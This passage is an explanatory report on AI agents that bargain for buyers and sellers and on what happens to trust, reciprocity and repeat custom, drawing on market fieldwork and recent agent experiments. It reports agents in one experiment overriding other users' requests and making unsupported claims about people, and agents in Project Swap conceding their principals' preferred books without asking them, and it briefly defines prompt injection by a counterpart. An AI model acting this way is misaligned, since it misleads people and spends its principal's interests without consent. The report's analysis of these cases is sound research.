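# AI agents that bargain for buyers and sellers, and what becomes of trust and reciprocity

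## Bargaining, relational norms and AI negotiators

In bargaining, a buyer and a seller exchange offers to settle the terms of a trade. People have long hired others to bargain for them, and some people and firms now use software to do it. An AI negotiator is an AI agent that exchanges offers and messages with the other side on someone else's behalf and can close a deal. The person or firm it bargains for is its principal, and the party it bargains with, human or AI, is its counterpart.

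Human bargaining involves more than price. Buyers return to the same sellers, sellers ask for less than they could get, and both remember how the last deal went. It is unclear what happens to these habits when AI agents bargain for both parties.

### What there is to divide

Suppose the seller of a used desk would accept no less than $40, and the buyer would pay no more than $70. These limits are their reservation prices. The $30 gap between them is the surplus, and any price from $40 to $70 divides it. At $50, the seller gets $10 of the surplus and the buyer gets $20. At $65, she gets $25 and he gets $5. Both would rather trade at either price than not trade, so their limits alone don't determine the price they will agree on. Each also has a reason to keep their own limit secret.

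A reservation price depends largely on the outside option, meaning what a party gets if it leaves and deals with someone else. Suppose a neighbour offers the seller $48 for the desk. Her reservation price rises to $48, the surplus shrinks to $22, and her gain from selling at $50 falls from $10 to $2. She now has more bargaining power, which mostly means that she can refuse more offers without ending up worse off.

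When price is the only issue, any dollar one side gains comes from the other. Commercial deals usually involve several issues, so the two sides can also increase the total surplus. Suppose a strawberry grower and a grocer have agreed on a price for Thursday delivery, but the grocer would prefer Tuesday. Two more days on the shelf are worth $200 to him, and rushing the delivery would cost the grower $60. If he pays her an extra $100 for Tuesday, he gains $100 and she gains $40, which raises the total surplus by $140. They would miss this gain if they negotiated only the price per box.

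Researchers call the first skill claiming value and the second creating it. Jared Curhan, a professor at MIT Sloan, also studies subjective value, which MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) describes as how negotiators feel about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship with the other side. A seller can get $65 for the desk but leave the buyer unwilling to deal with her again.

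### How an AI negotiator works

Developers build most current AI negotiators around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read and write ordinary prose. According to *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an agent differs from older software because it acts on its own to pursue goals that someone has given it in plain language. For example, a price-comparison site retrieves offers and leaves the user to decide what to do with them, while an agent can also write to the sellers.

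An AI negotiator's work starts with finding out what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market among the AI company's employees, a model interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The company's follow-up experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), used a short chat about people's taste in books. Firms tend to fill in something closer to a form. On NegotiateAI, a platform for trading fresh produce described in MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), sellers post their stock and buyers post their demand. An algorithm then checks whether the two overlap on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and negotiation opens only if they do.

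The answers become a mandate, the principal's instructions to the agent about goals, limits and manner of bargaining. A mandate often combines hard limits in code with a prompt, a written instruction that the model reads before it replies. A hard limit, such as a spending cap, can block an offer whatever the model has written, while a prompt works only as far as the model follows it. In NegotiateAI, each product has fixed guardrails and a prompt from the company, and its agent bargains in one of four styles (balanced, aggressive, cautious or collaborative). A price floor is easy to code, but an instruction such as "Don't squeeze the people we have bought from for years" has to go into the prompt, and people may not think to include it.

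The software then runs a loop in which it gives the model its mandate, the conversation so far and the counterpart's latest message. The model writes a reply, which may contain an offer, a question, an acceptance or a refusal, and the software sends it and waits for the answer. The model has no memory of earlier deals unless a developer stores them and feeds them back in. The counterpart's words reach the model as text, just as the principal's do, so a hostile counterpart can include a sentence written to look like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

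When two agents agree on a deal, NegotiateAI passes it to another agent, the Orchestrator, which recalculates the outside option by comparing the deal's expected value with that of the other negotiations still open. Suppose the deal is worth $1,000, and another negotiation has an 80 percent chance of closing at $1,400. The second is worth $1,120 on average, so the Orchestrator may hold the first deal back. In simulated trading, the agents reached agreement more than 90 percent of the time, and the Orchestrator approved 56 percent of those agreements. A human supervisor then approves, changes or rejects the deals the Orchestrator has approved. MIT IDE reports that the whole sequence takes 22 seconds, also in simulation, whereas growers and buyers used to spend days on the phone. In August 2026, a pilot with live suppliers and buyers was still to come.

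Other designs require human approval at different points, or not at all. In Project Deal, nobody approved anything once trading had begun, though Anthropic said it does not think agents should be deployed this way. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, described a more gradual arrangement in an interview reported in Chinese by 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong) in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first, Lio's agent only proposes each move, and a person confirms it. As customers come to trust the system, they let it bargain alone over purchases of thousands of dollars, then tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the sequence is plausible because a purchasing manager who would never let a new employee negotiate alone on the first day is unlikely to let a program do so.

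In the last step, execution, goods and money change hands, and the principal can still undo what the agent did. Hughes (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a vehicle because the offer was too good. Whether an agent's commitments are honored therefore also depends on the people behind it.

### Who faces whom

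Curhan and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University, whose framework MIT Sloan summarises, classify AI by its place at the negotiating table: in front of a party as its agent, beside or behind it as coach or support, or between the parties as mediator. *Making Sense of Negotiation and AI*, a journal article from the business school INSEAD, classifies AI's role as assistance, semi-automation or automation, depending on how much of the work it takes over. For trust and reciprocity, it matters more whether a person or an AI is on each side, which gives three arrangements.

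The American company CarEdge sells car buyers an AI agent that haggles with dealers. Each agent sets up its own email address and phone number and contacts dealers for the customer, according to the company's chief executive in Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025). A salesperson at the dealership still reads the messages and can be charmed, annoyed or worn out by them.

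Some AI agents advise a human negotiator instead of doing the talking themselves. One coaching system, ACE, spots mistakes in a practice negotiation and gives targeted feedback. In an experiment summarized by the Program on Negotiation at Harvard, people negotiated twice, and those who got ACE's feedback improved more than those who got none or got it by another method. Agents can also give advice during the talks. In Keil's example, a supplier asks for 10 percent more because oil has gone up by 10 percent, and Lio's system shows the buyer that only 30 percent of the part's material is oil-based.

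**Agent against agent.** Both principals delegate, and two programs exchange the messages. The discussion from here on is mainly about this case, because the people who hold the norms no longer take part in the bargaining. With a human on one side, embarrassment or gratitude can still have some of its usual effect. Between two agents, any restraint has to come from the mandates, the models' training or the marketplace's rules.

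Companies and consumers already use AI negotiators. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run them at scale on supplier deals with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The trade site Dealerfloor reported in February 2026 that CarEdge's agent, which cost $39.99 a month, was haggling for thousands of customers.

Some of this bargaining is new and does not replace negotiation between people. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take on many tasks that people would never have attempted, because trying will take so little effort. Keil made a similar point about corporate purchasing, where large firms often do not haggle over a $40,000 bill because nobody has the time. Such deals may have involved little personal contact to lose. The harder cases are trades in which the buyer and seller used to know each other and now negotiate through agents.

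### Relational norms and what can happen to them

A relational norm is a shared expectation about how trading partners treat each other beyond the terms of the current deal. Examples include giving a regular customer a better price and answering one concession with another, which is a form of reciprocity. Courts do not enforce these expectations, and the penalty for breaking them comes later, usually as lost business.

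That penalty can be large. In a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010), among customers who had recently paid a higher price for an item that the firm later discounted, those shown deeper discounts placed 14.8 percent fewer orders over the next 28 months. The effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) applies this idea to trade between agents in a mathematical model. The buyer has a reference cap, a price above which an offer counts as a breach. Every offer above the cap that the buyer can trace to the seller reduces a stock of "relationship capital", which supports later trade. The seller's best policy depends on how much of that stock remains, and under some conditions it is to respect the cap. The model does not include feelings, and software can in principle act on a norm without them, provided that something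 records the breach and somebody's future business depends on the record.

So we have to look at behaviour to tell what happens to a norm. In the desk example, suppose the human seller used to charge strangers $58 and regular customers $50.

A norm *disappears* if behaviour no longer depends on it. The seller's agent now settles at $58 with everyone. It may still greet the regular as a valued customer, but the greeting doesn't affect the price. The norm has also disappeared if an agent sells the desk to everyone for $50, because that generosity doesn't depend on the relationship. Running the same sale twice, with only the history between the parties changed, shows whether the terms depend on that history.

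A norm *persists* if agents give something up to keep it. The agent could get $58 from the regular but takes $50, which leaves its principal $8 worse off on this deal. She may earn the money back from the regular's later purchases, which is often why human sellers make such concessions. The sacrifice is still needed as evidence that the norm persists, because a language model can be courteous without giving anything up, so its courtesy shows very little.

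A norm *is exploited* if one side keeps it and the other profits from that. For example, a seller's agent gives regulars a lower price, and a buyer's agent presents its principal as a regular to get the desk for $50, but the principal never comes back. This counts as exploitation only if the $8 saving comes from the norm itself. If the seller's agent treats all buyers alike and the buyer's agent gets the same price by haggling better, the saving comes from unequal skill, which is a separate problem.

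Failed deals are harder to interpret. Xie shows that two agents can follow the same rule of fairness and still not trade, because each applies the rule to its own estimate of what the goods are worth. For example, two agents bargaining over a desk might both aim to split the surplus equally and both know that the seller will accept no less than $40. The seller's agent estimates that the desk is worth $90 to the buyer, so it asks for $65. The buyer's agent estimates $60, so it will pay no more than $50. Both agents are following the fairness rule and disagree only about the desk's value, but an observer who saw only the breakdown might conclude that fairness had disappeared from the market.

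## What fieldwork in markets found about trust and repeat custom

The two agents that failed to trade the desk disagreed about what it was worth. People in real markets have the same problem, and they also worry about late deliveries, unpaid debts and partners who cheat. Anthropologists and sociologists have watched traders deal with these problems or interviewed them at length. The traders they studied used relational norms for four purposes: to learn about quality, to restrain whichever side had more power, to repair deals that went wrong and to punish cheats.

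### Learning about quality

Sefrou, a Moroccan market town fifteen miles south of Fez, had some 25,000 to 30,000 people in the 1960s. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (2022) described its bazaar in *Sūq*, an essay first published in 1979, after several years of fieldwork. In 1968 he and a local storekeeper mapped five or six hundred shops in the town, noting each shop's trade, its owner and where the owner came from.

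The bazaar had no brand names, advertising or published prices. Grain sellers used a measure called the *medd*, whose size varied, and prices differed widely between sellers. A newcomer who asked ten sellers about wool would hear ten different prices but learn very little about the wool itself. Traders therefore put most of their effort into gathering information, and they made their living by knowing slightly more about a particular deal than the other party.

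Geertz used the word "clientelization" for repeat dealing between particular buyers and sellers, one of the two main methods traders used to find what they wanted. A buyer went back to sellers he already knew, usually about half a dozen for a given kind of goods and occasionally just one, instead of searching the whole market each time. Householders bought their morning lamb this way, and cloth sellers bought their weekly stock. The tie reduced the number of people whose honesty a trader had to judge, though buyer and seller each still tried to gain at the other's expense.

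The other method was bargaining. Geertz borrowed the economist Albert Rees's comparison between shopping for new and used cars. A new-car buyer collects quotes from several dealers, since cars of the same make and model hardly differ. A used-car buyer does better to examine a few cars closely, and may sensibly pay more for a friend's car because he knows how the friend drives. Most goods in Sefrou were like used cars, so a buyer learned more from a long haggle with one seller than from short ones with ten. Traders had separate words for haggling to test the market, which they did mostly with people they hardly knew, and haggling to close a deal, which they did with their regular partners.

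Buyers and sellers also learned from each other's offers. By custom the seller named a price first, the two then took turns, and neither could take back an offer. Suppose the desk seller opens at $80 and the buyer at $35. If she then drops to $68 and he rises to $48, both can infer that there is probably a price they would both accept. If she comes down a dollar at a time, there may be no such price. These signals are useful only while people follow the rules, and traders in Sefrou sometimes struck a person who named a price and then refused to trade at it.

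In a market like this, hardly any trader could earn a general reputation for honesty. A trader might be truthful with one regular partner and less so with another, so he had, as Geertz put it, "reputations, dozens of them". A buyer learned how far to trust a seller from their own past deals, and that knowledge was of little use to anyone else. An agent bargaining for the buyer without that history would therefore be in the same position as a stranger.

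In *The Etiquette of Bargaining in the Middle East* (1968), the Lebanese anthropologist Fuad Khuri described how buyers and sellers who did not yet trust each other began dealing. They called each other by kinship terms, used polite formulas and watched their manners, and any discourtesy ended the negotiation. Khuri thought the ritual reduced suspicion about the goods and the price, and let each side find out whether the other was reliable. Regular custom often followed, and occasionally friendship.

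Frank Fanselow, an anthropologist who had studied traders in southern India, doubted that culture explained much of this. In *The Bazaar Economy or How Bizarre Is the Bazaar Really?* (1990), he attributed haggling and regular custom to the kind of goods being sold. When a product has no brand and no standard grade or weight, the seller knows far more about it than the buyer, who must either inspect it carefully or find a seller he trusts. A buyer doesn't need to do either for a sealed packet of a familiar brand, and a shopkeeper can sell it to anyone at a fixed price. On this view, clientelization should fade as packaging and grading spread, whatever the local culture.

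Geertz had also listed variable goods and missing brands among the features of the bazaar, so he and Fanselow disagree mainly about how much the rest of the culture adds. If Fanselow is right, an AI negotiator that buys graded steel by the ton loses little by treating every mill as a stranger, while one that buys strawberries loses a lot. But the nature of the goods mainly explains why buyers need information. Traders also restrained themselves and repaired broken deals even when nobody doubted the quality.

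### Restraining the side with the upper hand

The law professor Stewart Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery. He warned that the sample might be biased, since he was still working out which questions to ask. Unlike the wool sellers of Sefrou, these firms traded goods that they could describe precisely and usually test.

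Sellers often didn't collect everything they were legally owed when a buyer cancelled an order. Suppose a company orders 1,000 widgets at $1 each, then cancels because it doesn't need them. The seller has already spent $200 on the order and expected to make $150 in profit. Under contract law, the buyer owed both amounts. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellation expected to pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to accept this. By custom, then, the seller gave up the $150. A lawyer said his industrial clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they didn't think of it as wrong.

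In produce markets the advantage shifts between buyers and sellers more often, because shortages favour sellers and gluts favour buyers. In *Pratik* (1961), the American anthropologist Sidney Mintz described the ties, called *pratik*, that women trading farm goods in Haiti's markets kept with particular suppliers and customers. A seller gave her regular buyer a little extra produce, a lower price or easier credit. She also held back stock for that buyer even if someone else wanted it, and the buyer waited for her regular supplier even if others had the same goods. Each woman gave up some gain when the market favoured her, in exchange for a surer sale or supply when it didn't.

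The sociologist Brian Uzzi (1996), in *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, found similar restraint in New York's garment trade. He spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms. Clothing manufacturers there hired outside contractors to cut and sew their clothes. There were hundreds of these contractors, and a manufacturer could easily replace one with another. The people he interviewed said price decided many of their dealings, but they set apart a smaller group of "close" or "special" partners. Uzzi called trade with these partners embedded, because the social tie affected how they did business. When work was scarce, some manufacturers gave orders to a close contractor who needed them to survive, even though another shop would have offered an immediate discount.

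Most of the close ties that Uzzi traced began with an introduction by a mutual friend or contact, or between people who already knew each other. In one case, a contractor cut fabric for Diana at 40 cents a garment when the job was worth 80. He had never dealt with her and knew only that her company was in difficulty, but Norman, a friend of both, had asked him to help. Diana signed no contract and promised no future orders, and her production manager said that nobody needed to mention returning the favour. The contractor trusted Diana because he trusted Norman. Her company later recovered.

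### Repairing a deal that has gone wrong

The businessmen Macaulay studied often had no binding contract to fall back on. A buyer's order form and a seller's acknowledgment had different conditions in small type on the back, but a clerk compared only the fronts and filed both. A packaging manufacturer that checked its orders for several days in 1953 found that 75 percent had no agreed terms or no binding contract. In 1956 the figure was 59.5 percent. The firm could lose money on such orders because it could not resell boxes with a customer's design on them.

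When something went wrong, people telephoned each other to work it out, and even those with a detailed agreement about late delivery often negotiated as though it didn't exist. One purchasing agent told Macaulay that you can't "read legalistic contract clauses at each other" and expect to do business again. Only five of 12 purchasing agents had ever taken part in a contract dispute with lawyers on both sides, and none had gone through a trial. A law firm with more than 40 lawyers and a large commercial practice handled about six contract trials a year.

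These businessmen also saw advantages in leaving things vague. A seller held to the letter of a contract would do only what it required, and neither side could adjust when circumstances changed. In the garment trade, a manufacturer that finds a fault in a roll of cloth can refuse to pay, leaving the supplier with the loss. One of Uzzi's interviewees explained that a manufacturer with a close tie to the supplier might instead use the cloth for a short jacket rather than a long one. Nobody could have written that solution into a contract beforehand, because it depends on where the fault is and what else the manufacturer could make.

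Repair also requires each side to give the other the benefit of the doubt. A manufacturer sends out fabric for 500 garments and gets 480 back. The contractor may have kept 20, but a trucker may have stolen the fabric, or the manufacturer may have sent too little. The executive who gave Uzzi this example said he had no way of knowing. Accusing an honest contractor would damage a useful relationship, but a dishonest one could exploit the manufacturer's good faith by taking 20 garments from every customer, which the executive called "a nice little business on the side".

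Traders in Sefrou used credit for nearly all but their smallest deals, so repairing a trading relationship usually meant dealing with an unpaid debt. A creditor might accept part of the money, say "what is past is dead" and start trading with the debtor again. Geertz noted that the renewed relationship tended to favour the creditor.

### Punishing cheats

The usual punishment was to stop buying. Macaulay found that some industrial buyers formalised the threat by sending report cards to their suppliers' top management. Too many Ds and Fs could bring trouble for the people responsible. Buyers could also hold back payment until the work satisfied them. Sellers had penalties too, which mattered most in a shortage, when a buyer who had built up no goodwill might get nothing.

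News of bad behaviour could spread beyond the two firms. Purchasing agents and salesmen in Wisconsin gossiped at trade meetings and country clubs, and a buyer who paid late risked a poor report from a credit-rating service. Buyers who made unusual demands became known for it, and suppliers gave them only what they were forced to give.

Gossip worked less well elsewhere. Uzzi found that reputation seldom guided garment makers to new partners, though he had expected it to. Firms opened and closed too quickly, and reports about them conflicted. Some people also kept quiet about their good customers so that competitors wouldn't approach them. One interviewee said that manufacturers could "play hit-and-run for years" before word caught up with them. In the Sefrou bazaar, with its many small traders, a cheat likewise lost one partner's trust but kept most of his other business. Personal ties were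 valuable in these two markets partly because public reputation was such a poor guide.

### The harm that close ties can do

Traders who deal mainly with friends give strangers few chances. New York manufacturers might give a trial order to a contractor who came without an introduction, but only when they were very busy. One executive guessed that perhaps one in ten such contractors would turn out to be good. Another told Uzzi that he would give a boiler or some racks to someone he knew who was starting a shop, but never to a stranger. Each of these decisions was prudent, but together they made it hard for capable newcomers to prove themselves.

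Outsiders in Morocco had similar difficulties. Newcomers to a trade in Sefrou had to learn its customs, and established traders kept people out by not teaching those customs. A villager with a few sheep to sell usually went to a middleman at a small local market. Brokers in Sefrou had access to better markets, but Geertz observed that they helped only people with the right connections. When a seller's generosity depends on who the buyer is, it can also reflect prejudice, as differences in car prices by the buyer's race and sex have shown.

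Close ties can also trap the people in them, but Uzzi's study of New York dress contractors linked concentrated business to a lower risk of failure. He used union records of the work that manufacturers sent to each contractor, squared each manufacturer's share of that work and added up the results. A contractor that did 40 percent of its work for one manufacturer, 50 percent for another and 10 percent for a third scored 0.42 (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01), while one that worked for a single manufacturer scored 1. During 1991, 125 of the 484 contractors closed. Other things being equal, his model predicted that 27 percent of contractors with the most scattered business would fail, against 14 percent of those with the most concentrated business.

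So concentrated ties seemed to help, but the manufacturers' other ties mattered too. Contractors were more likely to fail if their manufacturers dealt with everyone at arm's length or gave all their work to a few favourites. They did best when their manufacturers had some of both kinds of tie. *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (Uzzi, 1997) later explained that close ties become harmful past a certain point because they expose firms to outside shocks and cut them off from information beyond their own circle. About 15 percent of the dress contractors did all their work for one manufacturer and would have to find entirely new customers if it moved abroad.

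These figures are weaker evidence about trust than they seem. The union recorded how much work firms exchanged, and Uzzi treated concentrated work as a sign of a close tie because his interviewees said the two went together. Healthy contractors may also attract steady customers, which would produce the same pattern. Uzzi controlled for age and size but acknowledged that records from such a short period could not show whether the health or the steady custom came first.

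Trading mostly with a few partners may also reflect dependence. In the conceptual article *Reconsidering embeddedness*, Klein argues that when one firm has much more power than the other, social ties can encourage exploitation instead of preventing it. Some of Macaulay's cases fit this argument. Car manufacturers wrote detailed agreements that left their parts suppliers with few or no legal rights. One large company required its suppliers to sign a form accepting its terms, and its purchasing agent threw away any conflicting forms they sent back. A small supplier that has relied on such a customer's goodwill has nothing to enforce if that goodwill ends.

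Friendliness can be a sales tactic. Khuri noted that sellers' tricks worked only after they had established trust, and that dishonest sellers used the same kinship terms and courtesies as honest ones. Those who did it well became known for knowing how to "handle" people. In Wisconsin, salesmen took purchasing agents to dinner and gave them Christmas presents, hoping to make more sales. The buyer's engineers sometimes returned a seller's help by writing specifications that only that seller could meet. The purchasing agent enjoyed the dinner, but his employer paid if the friendship led to a worse price. An AI negotiator doesn't benefit from dinners, so delegating to software may spare employers this cost.

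### Why people kept the norms

Those purchasing agents and salesmen were already bargaining for someone else, and relational norms survived that kind of delegation. Some pairs had dealt with each other for five to 25 years. They had personal reasons to behave well, such as winning the next order, avoiding an angry call from a customer or keeping a friendship. An AI negotiator has no such reasons of its own, so what it needs to maintain a norm depends on why people maintained it.

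Many economists would say that traders cooperate out of self-interest. Two traders who expect enough future business with each other gain more by cooperating than by cheating once and losing that business. *Contacts and Contracts* (2003), a book chapter on how firms manage the risks of a transaction, similarly argues that past dealings and the prospect of more reduce the danger of opportunism, so the partners have less need of costly contracts. The lawsuits that Macaulay described also fit this explanation. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts involved a manufacturer that had cancelled a dealer's franchise. The dealer had lost money and had no future business to protect, so he sued.

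Repeat custom may not require people to think about the future. Gérard Weisbuch, Alan Kirman and Dorothea Herreiner studied records of individual sales at the wholesale fish market in Marseille, where some 45 sellers dealt with several hundred buyers and nobody posted prices. In *Market Organisation and Trading Relationships* (2000), they reported that many buyers bought nearly all of a given kind of fish from one seller, many others shopped around, and few did something in between.

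They explained this with a model in which each buyer keeps a running score for every seller. A profitable purchase raises the seller's score, scores fade over time, and the buyer tends to visit sellers with higher scores. His behavior depends on his average daily profit (π), the fraction of a score that fades each day (γ), and how strongly scores influence his choice (β). With two equally good sellers, he divides his visits evenly in the long run if βπ/γ is less than 2, and settles mainly on one of them if it is more than 2. At a ratio of 3, he goes to the same seller on about 93 percent of his visits. If he then came to the market half as often, his average daily profit would halve, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and he would divide his visits evenly. In the real market, too, buyers who came often tended to be more loyal.

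In this model, loyalty grows out of habit and past profit, without anyone feeling grateful or keeping a promise. Repeat custom is therefore weak evidence that buyers feel any obligation. A program that learned from its own results could become loyal in the same way.

Other evidence is harder to explain by profit alone. One manufacturer in Uzzi's study decided to move all its production to Asia. It told its close contractors nine months ahead, so that they could look for other work, but did not tell its arm's-length contractors. The warning was risky, because contractors who knew the orders would stop had less reason to do careful work. The manufacturer trusted them to maintain quality, and one contractor told Uzzi separately that he had done so to repay the gesture. He denied that he was protecting his reputation, saying that other firms would have blamed the manufacturer for leaving, not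 him.

If people cooperate only for the sake of future business, this cooperation should have stopped once the end was in sight. There are reasonable doubts about this single case, because nine months of orders remained, the manufacturer might have needed the contractors again if the move failed, and people like to give flattering accounts of their motives. But the manufacturer treated its two groups of contractors differently while planning to leave both, and the contractor had noticed the difference and responded to it. Some sense of obligation seems the simplest explanation, even if both men were also considering their own interests.

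Geertz described something similar in Sefrou. A buyer and a seller who could reach a deal had a moral duty to do so, and people complained when someone walked away from a partner who was still making concessions. He also thought the duty was useful, because if negotiations often failed for no reason, nobody could learn anything from them. Khuri likewise found that a trader's social standing was at stake in bargaining, and that a good reputation for it brought respect as well as sales. A norm can begin as a sensible way to do business and become part of how a trader wants others to see him, so he may keep following it when it is no longer profitable.

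When a principal delegates, the two motives lead to different results. Suppose the desk seller gives her many regular customers the $50 price because it brings them back. An agent that can recognise regulars and aims for long-run profit has good reason to keep that price without any instruction about friendship. If she sells only standard goods that buyers can check for themselves, the agent may find that the discount no longer adds to profit, and she might be content to drop it.

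If one regular is moving abroad and wants a last desk, an agent that counts only future sales will charge him $58. If the seller feels that she owes him the old price, she has to say so in the mandate, or the norm will end when she delegates. Likewise, an agent could easily send the garment manufacturer's nine months' notice, but only if told to. The manufacturer delivered his notice in person. He had not visited those shops for years, and he said he went to show that he was sensitive to the contractors' needs. A message from an agent would have given them the same nine months to find work, but without the visit.

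## How a person's wishes about a relationship reach the agent

A principal who delegates has to explain why the other side deserves special treatment, which the manufacturer who warned his close contractors did not have to do. Suppose a man sends an AI negotiator to buy a desk from a woman whose shop he passes every week, and tells it, "Be fair to this seller, I will see her again." The instruction will affect the price only if he thinks to give it, the model interprets it as he meant it, and the agent still follows it when her side asks for more money.

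### What people leave unsaid

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between preferences that a person cannot fully state and preferences that the agent misinterprets. They expect better models to misinterpret less. But even a very good model cannot act on a wish that nobody has mentioned and that it cannot infer.

Models can infer some preferences that a person hasn't stated. Shahidi and colleagues describe a study in which people who do paid tasks online wrote down what they liked. One wanted games and puzzles, nothing longer than 30 minutes and no audio recording. A model could use this description to rank new tasks, and could reasonably guess that the person would also dislike recording video. A wish about a relationship is harder to guess because it concerns one particular person. If a buyer asks an agent to "find me a desk for under $70", the agent can't tell from the request that the buyer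 owes the seller a favour.

Someone who haggles in person doesn't have to state his wishes about the relationship, because he can act on them as he bargains. If he sees the seller hesitate, he can stop pressing. If he delegates to an agent, he has to anticipate that moment during an interview about desks and prices. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a participant named Rowan wanted the agent to talk like an exasperated character, which is easy to grant because adopting a voice costs nothing. Fairness to a counterpart costs money, so the agent needs to know how much its principal is willing to spend on it.

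An agent with access to old records could raise the subject itself. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that notices its user keeps choosing houses near parks and asks about it. A desk seller's agent could notice that she has always given regulars the $50 price. It would still have to ask her why, because her records would look the same whether she felt grateful to those customers, wanted them to come back or just disliked haggling with people she knew.

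### What the agent reads into the words

If a buyer tells his agent to "be fair", the agent still has to decide what price that means. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay up to $70. The agent might aim for $55, which splits the surplus equally, though it would have to guess her minimum first. It might pay $58 because she charges strangers that much, or offer $50 because he paid that last time. The buyer could defend any of these prices as fair. He may also have meant something that has little to do with price, such as not making a fuss about a scratch on the leg.

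A prompt can also convey things its writer never meant to say. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that then bargained as buyers and sellers. Results varied widely depending on who wrote the instructions, even though the agents used the same model. Principals' gender and personality helped predict how their agents did, although nobody had told the agents about either. The paper uses the term "machine fluency" for skill at getting an agent to do what its principal wants.

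This matters for relational norms because a personal trait may reach the agent more easily than a specific wish. Suppose the desk seller dislikes conflict and writes a gentle, apologetic mandate. Her agent may give way to everyone who pushes, so regulars and strangers alike get the desk for $50. The regulars still get their discount, but it no longer has anything to do with their repeat business.

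### How much a short interview told the agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published Project Swap, a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. After each person had a five-minute chat about what they liked to read, a Claude agent pitched, haggled and swapped on their behalf with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The company hoped everyone would end up with a good book to read over the summer. Participants also ranked ten books, and the researchers used these rankings to measure how well the agents had captured their tastes.

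On average, the agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their principals' on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Still, an agent choosing between two of these books picked at random would take the one its principal liked less about four times in ten. Anthropic found that the agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

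Those scores were for taste in books, the subject of the chat. A participant who wanted to do a colleague a favor would probably have had to say so without being asked.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did, and instructions had also had little effect in Project Deal. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, adds that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better than others. These results need not conflict with those of Imas and his co-authors, who kept the model the same, which made differences between prompts easier to see.

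A wish can therefore come through the interview intact and still have little effect on the bargaining. If a model tends to push for the best price, "be fair" may change its tone more than its price. Project Swap compared general styles of bargaining, though, and a more exact instruction might have had more effect. Rather than rely on an adjective, the desk seller would be wise to give the agent a list of her regulars and have the software cap their price at $50, because the cap will hold however the model tends to bargain.

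### A norm kept, or a principal's book given away

According to 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap deliberately accepted books that ranked lower in their principals' preferences so that every agent could bring a book home for its user. A norm of sharing seems to have persisted among them, but any loss fell on their principals, who might have enjoyed other books more. The contractor who cut Diana's fabric at half price, by contrast, lost his own money.

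Whether this was disloyal depends on what the principal wanted. One participant might have been embarrassed to take the best novel while a colleague went home with nothing, so an agent that settled for her third choice did what she would have done herself. But someone who joined the swap only to get that novel would have reason to complain if his agent made the same concession.

Most participants would probably have approved of their agents' cooperation, since they were colleagues giving away used books at an event meant to leave everyone with something to read. The agents may also have sacrificed less than it appears. The participants' own rankings were used for scoring, so the agents had to infer preferences from the chat. Those inferences matched the rankings on only 61 percent of pairs, so some of the books that agents accepted as a concession may have been ones their principals preferred.

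An ordinary market has no such shared purpose. If the desk seller needs the money for rent, an agent that takes $8 less so that another buyer can afford a desk is being generous at her expense. It would be different if she had asked for that in the mandate, or had at least known when she chose the model that it tended to do this.

Lawyers face a version of this problem, and Anthropic has asked law firms how they handle it. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the question as how a machine can be loyal to its client without steamrolling the counterpart. Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, though the company declined to comment. One rule lawyers follow would also work for agents. A lawyer can be courteous and give way on small points, but the client decides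 whether to settle. An agent in Project Swap could have asked its principal, "Would you take your second choice so that nobody goes without?" Answering would have taken a few seconds, and either answer would have settled whether the concession was loyal.

Agents that look after only their own principals can cause trouble too. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four everyday settings in which several users' agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Agents sharing a budget did better with a team leader and clearly stated priorities. Group food orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages. Both fixes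 were rules for the whole group, and neither required an agent to work out how considerate its principal wanted it to be.

### Keeping a person in the bargaining

A principal who struggles to put a wish into words could delegate only part of the work. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing so in an experiment in which 243 people played a trading game in groups of three.

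Each player held chips of several colours, and each colour had a different private value for each player. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. A game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on the value they had gained.

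Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. A Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasoning but not stop it. Players could ignore the AI on any turn, and nobody else could see whether they had used it. The same Gemini model powered all three.

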